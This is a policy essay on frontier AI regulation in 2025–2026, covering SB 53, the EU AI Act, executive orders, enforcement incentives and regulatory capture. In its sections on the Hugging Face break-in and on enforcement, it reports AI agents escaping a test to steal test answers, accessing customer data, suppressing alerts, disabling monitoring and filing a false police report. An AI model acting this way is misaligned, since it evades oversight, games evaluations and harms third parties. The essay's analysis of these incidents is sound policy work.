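It is harder to argue that California gave up deliberation. The expert group worked for about nine months, and its final report noted that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks had grown since its March 2025 draft, three months earlier. In Collingridge's terms, the veto let the legislature gain some knowledge before acting, but it also left a 15-month gap with no law in force, which could have caused harm.

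New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, just over a year after she signed it. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after it was signed, which suggests that a law of this kind does not need a long phase-in. Developers that already comply with SB 53 should need even less time.

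Colorado was quicker than any of the others to pass a broad AI law, but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the original act, which covered high-risk AI, in May 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047. The state then postponed it, and in May 2026 Polis signed a narrower replacement. The new law drops the high-risk category and mainly requires companies to tell people when AI is involved in decisions about matters such as jobs or housing.

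### Three days in June

The US executive can act faster than any legislature. Its directive of June 12, 2026 required an export licence for Anthropic's most advanced models. The Commerce Department had previously aimed its AI export controls at hardware, mainly chips. It could apply them to models without a vote because Congress had already given it the general power to license exports.

The order shows the problems that acting so quickly can cause. It was too broad in effect, since customers of every nationality lost access when Anthropic withdrew the models. It was also too narrow to work as a rule for the industry, because the licence requirement applied to particular models from one company and other developers could learn little from it about which abilities would bring the same treatment. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days. Customers who had built products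 on the model had no warning that the restrictions would be imposed or lifted.

If the alarm was mistaken, the government's quick reversal meant the error lasted only 18 days, and Collingridge might have preferred that to a bad statute that lasts a decade. But the government could reverse itself quickly only because so few procedures bound it, and the same lack of procedures lets it act arbitrarily.

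Executive action can also be revoked for reasons unrelated to AI. President Joe Biden's main executive order on AI safety, issued in October 2023, required developers to share safety test results with the government. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect then, but they remain law.

Trump's order on reviewing models, Executive Order 14409, also dates from June 2026. It lets developers give the government exclusive access to new models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests, so outsiders cannot see the threshold. Participation is voluntary, but in the same month the government imposed a restriction on Anthropic that the company could not decline.

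### The state of federal law

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute on how developers build or release frontier models. Much of the federal effort has gone into pre-emption, which means stopping states from making their own rules on the subject by passing a federal statute that overrides them. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

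Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to attach conditions to some federal funding. It exempts state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own purchasing. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed the order.

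Two proposals in Congress would go further. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the draft is 269 pages long and would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Other House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

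The Senate's version is tougher on developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The Senate's version would also override state laws. Neither proposal has become law.

A single national rule would spare developers from following a different version in every state, and it could go well beyond SB 53 by including compulsory audits or a power to block releases. But if Congress suspended state laws first and the federal rules arrived late, as the European ones did, the country would lose its quickest source of binding rules in the meantime. Over three years, the length of tasks AI can complete would double 5.6 times at METR's slowest rate.

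### Can a statute keep up?

Defenders of regulation reply that a statute can set the general duty and leave the details that go out of date to something easier to change. The EU has tried several ways of doing this, with mixed results.

The EU's AI Act left the technical detail of its rules for high-risk systems to Europe's standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Engineers probably write better technical rules than members of parliament, but the standards were late, which was one of the main reasons the Commission gave for postponing the rules.

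The code of practice for general-purpose models went better. It explains how a developer can meet its duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Its drafters finished it on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began. The Commission can have it revised without reopening the Act. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories to a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Both codes are voluntary. A developer that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's duties, but it can propose its own way of doing so, and the AI Office then has to judge whether that is good enough.

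Legislators can also build in ways to update a law. The Commission may change the compute threshold, designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk, or add to the list of high-risk uses without a new act of parliament. This meets much of the objection to fixed numbers, provided the Commission acts in time. California's law is harder to update. From January 2027 a state department must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

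So far, the most important update to the AI Act has come through ordinary legislation. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the Omnibus was the first formal amendment of the Act. It took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, so the EU can change a law quickly when a deadline is close. The Omnibus mainly postponed duties, but it also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on December 2, 2026. Reopening a law lets people push to weaken it as well as strengthen it.

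The most durable approach is to define the duty by the outcome it requires. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever form those risks take, and the Senate's duty of care would work similarly. Such a duty can cover a danger nobody had foreseen when the law passed, which makes it the best available answer to the Collingridge dilemma. The drawback is that a developer may not know whether it has done enough to comply until a regulator or a court decides.

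SB 53 avoids some of that uncertainty by requiring each large developer to publish and follow its own safety framework, the rules it uses to assess and reduce severe risks. A company can revise its framework far faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but it also decides how demanding the framework will be. Under either approach, the law keeps up with AI only if someone outside the company can tell whether its precautions are adequate. That is becoming harder even for specialists. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

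## Enforcing AI laws against large developers

To enforce an AI law against a developer, a regulator must learn of the breach, obtain proof, show that the law covers what happened, and impose a penalty that changes how the company behaves. Developers have an advantage at every step because they run the models, keep the records and, in California, write many of the rules that bind them.

Suppose a regulator must learn about a breach, prove it, and then persuade a court that the law applies, with an even chance of success at each step. It would penalize the company for only one breach in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Even if the regulator learned of every breach, it would penalize only one in four.

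### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard condition for deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about its expected profit will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authorities catch and fine it, F is the fine, and G is what it gains from the breach.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, which is between OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates in the summer of 2026, takes in that much in about ten minutes. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the ceiling under the AI Act as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For the same company, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

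Suppose that skipping a risk assessment lets the company release a model a week early, gaining it $20 million, about 2% of a week's revenue. A single SB 53 fine could not deter the company even if detection were certain. A 1.4% chance of the AI Act's maximum fine would be enough, and the one-in-eight chance from the earlier example gives an expected fine of $187.5 million. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the Commission imposed a tenth of it, the expected fine at the same one-in-eight chance would be $18.75 million, less than the company would gain by skipping the assessment.

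Under Becker's condition, a small agency can also make up for catching few offenders by raising fines, since doubling the fine F compensates for halving the probability p of being caught. But the AI Act requires fines to be proportionate, and a judge is unlikely to uphold a billion-dollar fine for a missing document.

Companies have more to lose than the fine. Anthropic gave up its hidden restriction on rival research in about a day, though no regulator had fined it. A company found to have broken a safety law could lose customers or investors even if the fine were trivial. The gain could also be far larger than $20 million if being a week ahead decides who wins a major customer. A regulator can't easily estimate either the loss or the gain.

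### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. The models that had escaped from its test were running as agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. According to California's later complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents were apparently trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing services.

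California's SB 53, a law about severe AI risks, was in force at the time but did not apply. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe.

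The state therefore found out about the break-in because OpenAI chose to announce it, and Benifei complained that Brussels had learned of it the same way. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents already applied, but the AI Office could not enforce it until twelve days after the announcement.

Senator Wiener told Pho's publication, Mission Local, that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. He has a point about reporting, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could still have argued over whether the break-in met that test, but the bill at least covered near misses.

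On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their own systems better while they build models. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

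That definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it would miss other things agents have done. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups, cites news reports that one AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. An agent can send a false report without bypassing any security controls, and vote counts may not be confidential. If California adopts OpenAI's wording unchanged, its law could again fail to cover an incident.

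### When companies write their own rules

SB 53 holds OpenAI to the Frontier Governance Framework, the safety framework it published in May 2026. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI must give the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier determines which safeguards the company has to use.

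In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the published reports for any of the three major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that document includes no assessment for loss of control, even though OpenAI had lost control of its agents in July.

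OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices line up with legal requirements. This doesn't account for the missing tiers, though it may fairly describe how the company works. If a court agreed with the Midas Project on all three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, about half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

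In a similar dispute in February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied it and said the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the Preparedness Framework. California officials would not say whether they were investigating. OpenAI was therefore interpreting an ambiguous rule that it had written itself. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and California could treat safety frameworks the same way.

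Attorney General Rob Bonta has since acted against OpenAI, though mainly over the break-in. On September 30 he served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, and his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The same day, Bonta told a business conference that his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in November, but press accounts of the complaint describe claims under older laws and do not mention SB 53.

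A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less, because an outsider can check whether a developer has kept a commitment to four categories and three tiers but can hardly check a promise to "take appropriate measures." SB 53 limits this by listing subjects that every framework must cover, including how the company sets its risk thresholds and secures its weights, but it doesn't say how strict the answers must be. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the July break-in, and SB 53 permits the company to make them stricter or looser.

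### "Trust but verify"

Defenders of SB 53 reply that nobody yet knows enough to write the detailed rules into a statute. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, makes this case in *Trust but Verify* (2026), its guide to putting the law into practice. The guide describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. SB 53 addresses it by relying on the companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then check their claims. California's expert group proposed this approach in 2025.

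Letting developers choose their own precautions makes sense in a law's first few years. If they try different ones and publish the results, legislators can later require those that worked. Legislators would learn much less if the statute imposed a single method from the start. But companies will only produce useful evidence if somebody checks it, and SB 53 relies far more on trust than on verification. It does not require an outside audit or give the state the right to test a model.

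The most important check so far came from Bonta's investigation. Xinhua reports that, according to his complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested those figures yet, and OpenAI may have had reasons for disclosing fewer, such as counting related incidents together. If the figures are correct, anyone relying on OpenAI's public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

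The Carnegie guide says California should go beyond SB 53. It recommends that the state build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The guide's list of contributors also shows how few experts there are to check the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a writer of the guide, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, now works at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. California is competing for these experts with the companies it has to check. The guide discloses all three moves, and they don't make its argument wrong.

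### The AI Office's first months

The EU's AI Office has stronger tools than California for obtaining evidence. Stan reports that refusing one of its requests for information is punishable in itself, and that the rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The office therefore doesn't have to prove that a model is unsafe before acting against a developer that withholds documents.

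The European Commission has few people to enforce the AI Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. If they were split among ten developers, three or four people would have to examine each developer's new models every few months. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, which could help, but those experts would come from the same small field.

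The office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers to have already worked out whether their models fall under the Act, prepared their documentation, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, says supervision had been "very cooperative" until then.

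The office also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowing, and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. These should help it learn about breaches without waiting for developers to announce them. A whistleblower could report an internal incident like the July break-in, while customers are more likely to notice problems with a released model.

The requests have produced no publicly known finding or fine so far. This is unsurprising, because the Commission takes a long time to act against large technology companies. It opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a developer that broke the AI Act in August 2026 would not be fined until 2028, when the model would probably be several generations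 old.

### Older laws

Most enforcement against AI developers in the United States has used laws that long predate frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry without a new statute. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later ordered Anthropic executives to testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

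State attorneys general have gone further and filed suits. The Florida Attorney General's Office says it filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. PPC Land (2026) reports that it seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names Sam Altman personally. Suing an executive could deter managers who would treat a fine on the company as a business expense.

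By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The states allege that ChatGPT harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product and will keep improving it.

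California's suit, which Bonta filed on November 16, is different because it concerns experiments inside the company. The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did. Those disclosures could justify investigating them too, but they do not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices.

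The Unfair Competition Law has a smaller penalty per violation than SB 53, but the total can be large because judges can count violations by the number of times a company misled someone. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. The law's civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents against the two OpenAI entities that Bonta sued, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians, each entity would owe $2.5 billion, well above the AI Act's maximum for the same company.

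Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. In Becker's terms, this reduces the gain (G) instead of raising the fine (F), so adding a modest fine could be enough to deter violations. In practice, calculating how much of a model's profit came from careless testing would be hard.

Like the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, these older laws don't go out of date when models change, but it is hard to predict how courts will apply them. California judges accepted public nuisance claims against makers of lead paint, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. A deception claim requires a misleading statement or omission, so it is harder to bring against a company that says little about safety. SB 53 may help even if the state never collects a fine under it, because it forces developers to publish statements about their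 precautions, which prosecutors can compare with the evidence.

Private groups have also used the Unfair Competition Law. On November 12, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other plaintiffs sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property and cannot collect civil penalties. A judge may also hesitate to stop a whole industry under a general business statute. The attorney general's case is more likely to succeed, partly because it targets one company's conduct and draws on that company's answers.

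### What legislators could fix

Several weaknesses in SB 53 come from choices that the legislature could reverse. The easiest change would be to lower the reporting threshold to include near misses. The state would then receive more reports and need staff to identify the serious ones, a problem the Carnegie guide already raises, but it would no longer have to rely on voluntary announcements.

Higher fines would also be simple to write into law. If a violation gains a company $20 million and has a one-in-eight chance of being penalized, the fine must exceed $160 million to deter it. That is 160 times SB 53's maximum for one violation but only 0.32% of the example company's revenue, so California could deter the violation with a fine set at a far lower percentage of revenue than the EU's. The obstacle is political. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025)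 reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed, and that the bill's sponsors traded away safety and liability provisions.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. The law's main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers that the company has skipped a test may not qualify. Extending protection to all employees and contractors would cost the state little and make it more likely to learn of a breach.

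More money for staff would help both California and the AI Office, up to a point. Governments can't match the developers' pay, but they don't need research teams that rival the developers'. Regulators can detect many breaches, including the one the Midas Project alleges, just by checking whether a company kept its promises. Legislators could make that easier by requiring every framework to state its tests and thresholds in a form that outsiders can check.

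Laws are much harder to write for incidents that the developer itself has missed. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, OpenAI did not discover the July break-in until days after it happened. Boone, citing California's complaint, writes that the company reported in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company cannot report an incident that nobody there has noticed, even if the law requires it to. A duty to monitor, which OpenAI itself proposed, would reduce the problem, but the regulator would need to be able to tell whether the monitoring worked.

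Tougher penalties can also discourage candour. Bonta used OpenAI's October disclosure, and a research report the company published a month later, as evidence against it. Other developers may decide to publish less. A legislature could set lower penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and much higher ones for those it conceals. That would encourage disclosure only if companies believed outsiders had a reasonable chance of finding what they hid.

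## How regulation affects competition

SB 53 and the AI Act govern conduct, such as how a company tests a model and what it discloses. Complying with them does not reduce a company's market power, which is the subject of competition law. A developer could report every incident on time, publish every test result, and still double its prices or cut off a customer.

Some critics think safety statutes add to large companies' advantage over smaller ones. Compliance may cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. Both have happened in other industries, but there is less evidence for AI, and some of it suggests the opposite.

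### The cost of compliance

A risk assessment takes roughly the same number of lawyers and engineers whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A cost like this, K, is therefore added to the fixed development cost F in the earlier formula, and the average cost per unit becomes (F + K)/q + c. The table shows how much cost two hypothetical values of K would add per dollar of sales.

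| Annual sales | Added cost if K is $5m | Added cost if K is $50m |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | 50 cents | $5.00 |
| $450m | 1.1 cents | 11.1 cents |
| $4.5bn | 0.1 cents | 1.1 cents |
| $45bn | 0.01 cents | 0.1 cents |

The second row shows a hypothetical small seller behind the frontier, which made about 8.7 cents on each $1 unit after compute costs. If K is $5 million, it still makes 7.6 cents per unit. If K is $50 million, it loses 2.4 cents per unit, while a company with Anthropic's 2025 sales is barely affected. A costly enough rule could therefore remove the kind of low-priced seller that holds down the leaders' prices.

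California addresses this with a revenue threshold. SB 53's heaviest duties begin at $500 million, so this seller, with $450 million in sales, would escape them. A company that crosses the threshold takes on the whole cost at once, and if that cost were $50 million, it would be a tenth of the company's revenue. But SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, so its real cost is probably much closer to the table's lower figure, which is a minor expense for a company that already spends hundreds of millions on chips. A licensing system could hurt a small developer far more, because a start-up with enough cash for a year cannot easily wait six months for permission.

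### What happened after the GDPR

The best measurements of how regulation affects competition come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It covers companies of almost any size and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and other services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, while appearing to be a French user, and recorded which suppliers' servers each site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15% fewer suppliers. The sites mostly kept the big suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration rose by 17%.

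Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the squares. A market of ten equal companies scores 0.10. A 17% rise takes the score to 0.117, equivalent to a market of between eight and nine equal companies. By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. Only advertising remained more concentrated, by 6.3%.

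The rebound is hard to interpret. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have returned to their old suppliers because they had stopped worrying about the law. Stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last. Supplier use had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group for estimating what would have happened without the GDPR. They put more weight on the one-week result because three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline.

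Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported a larger effect. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps. Launches of new apps fell by 47.2%. They used a model of how developers decide whether to launch an app to estimate that this drop would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by 32%.

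A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had removed many of these apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Apple's store had no comparable drop, although the GDPR applied equally there. The critics accept that the law may have made some apps unviable, but they don't think anyone can separate its effect from that of Google's actions without data that only Google has.

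This is a serious objection to the one-third figure. Janßen and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't depend on the store's totals. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching one. This suggests the law had some effect, but it can't show that a third of all apps left because of it. Nor does a fall in the number of apps by itself mean that large companies gained market share.

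The app study's findings don't apply well to frontier developers. Most apps earn very little, so a modest legal bill can make one unprofitable, whereas training a frontier model requires a far larger budget than an app maker has. The findings may be more relevant to the small companies that build products on top of these models. For example, the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to makers of recruitment software, many of which are closer in size to an app developer than to OpenAI.

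The website study is more worrying for AI. According to Johnson and colleagues, the websites' own choices drove the concentration, and websites may have favoured large suppliers because they seemed legally safer. A bank choosing an AI model could favour large developers for the same reason. Exempting small developers from a safety law wouldn't prevent this, and it might hurt them if the bank's lawyers wanted to see paperwork that exempt developers don't have to produce.

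### Regulatory capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Established companies might welcome a licensing rule, for instance, because it keeps newcomers out. They tend to get the rules they want because the gains go to a few companies while the costs are spread across many customers. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year, the companies behind it gain $200 million a year, while each customer would save only $2 a year by defeating it.

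People who accuse AI companies of capture usually mean this version. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture more broadly, as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. Capture can therefore result in a weakened law or no law at all. Influence alone doesn't count, because regulators often need what companies know.

In early 2024, researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most worried that the industry would obtain weak rules or none, which is nearly the opposite of Stigler's concern that companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. One expert pointed to attempts to raise the AI Act's compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence (15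 of the 17 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13) and influence over academics (10). Most did not think the industry had already captured US policy.

Seventeen interviews can't show how common regulatory capture is, and the counts reflect how often experts mentioned a channel of influence, not how well it works. The interviews also took place before the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describing AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

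The history of California's laws fits the experts' fear better than Stigler's theory. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI, the largest of the large developers, also opposed SB 53, which it would have had reason to support if the law protected them from competition. The lobbying that succeeded made the law weaker. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which would fit Stigler's theory, but the law binds Anthropic and exempts most of its smaller rivals.

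Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies had been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He still opposed a central AI regulator, partly because other groups would try to influence it too. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies have reasons to want limits on a technology that could replace some of their work.

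Because the companies control the expertise, as Asawa and Gonzalez pointed out, it is also risky to address slow regulation just by legislating faster. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to regulatory capture.

Having no rules can also favour incumbents. Without a public standard, cautious customers have little to judge suppliers by except reputation, which newcomers lack. Unclear law also favours companies with larger legal budgets. OpenAI can afford to defend itself against eight states at once under statutes not written for AI, whereas one such suit could bankrupt a start-up. A short, clear safety law might therefore make competition fairer, despite the cost of compliance.

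### Lobbying and election money

Frontier AI companies spend modest sums on lobbying by their own standards. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying. Meta reported about $26 million, but it also lobbies on many subjects other than AI.

Much more money has gone into elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traced spending by two rival networks. OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors funded Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. Its backers want to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which favours tighter regulation, received $1 million from Dario Amodei. Anthropic itself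 gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it went to elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and New York State Assembly member who had written the RAISE Act. Bores lost in June. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

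Leading the Future then became more cautious. By October 26, it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, which Sledge's sources attribute to public hostility to AI. The network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

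Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though the group is on one side of that fight and has also received AI money.

The spending may still have influenced legislation despite these results. State legislators considering an AI bill have now seen what happened to Bores and know that Leading the Future has millions left. If this deters some of them from introducing bills, the effect would be almost impossible to measure. The spending does show that AI companies and their investors disagree about regulation strongly enough to fund opposing campaigns, so a theory of capture that treats them as one industry will leave a lot unexplained.

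### The quarrel over open models

In July 2026, accusations of regulatory capture shifted from safety laws to proposals for restricting Chinese open-weight models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote on X that "the leading closed labs" wanted "the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The technology investor Brad Gerstner made a similar accusation. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of using safety rules to hold back start-ups, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*.

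Sacks was responding to Ball, who had posted about Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 17. Ball's words, quoted in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026), only partly support the charge. He did not call for a ban, and wrote that he "might be fine" with open weights at Kimi K3's level of risk. But he also called open-weight models "ungovernable", and said they discourage investment in AI and would eventually make it a state-provided service. He expected the Trump administration to see Chinese models as a threat, and suggested that a warning about possible hidden backdoors would be enough to deter regulated companies: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." Dellinger took this as advice to the government, though it could also be a forecast.

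Ball's argument about investment may be right. If customers can get nearly the same model for much less, investors have less reason to finance the next one. But Ball works for OpenAI, which would lose those sales, so one would expect him to argue this. Sacks has interests too. Dellinger cites a report that Sacks held nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI, and thinks Sacks cares more about stopping regulation than about open models. Two years earlier, Wei and colleagues had warned that companies and investors often make self-serving accusations of regulatory capture.

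The companies' formal positions support Sacks less than he claimed, since OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and Anthropic denied wanting a ban. But in the same statement, Anthropic also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" (quoted in Willison, 2026), which train a model on another model's answers. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, described the campaign against distillation as largely regulatory capture, because the only remedies proposed would greatly benefit the companies asking for them.

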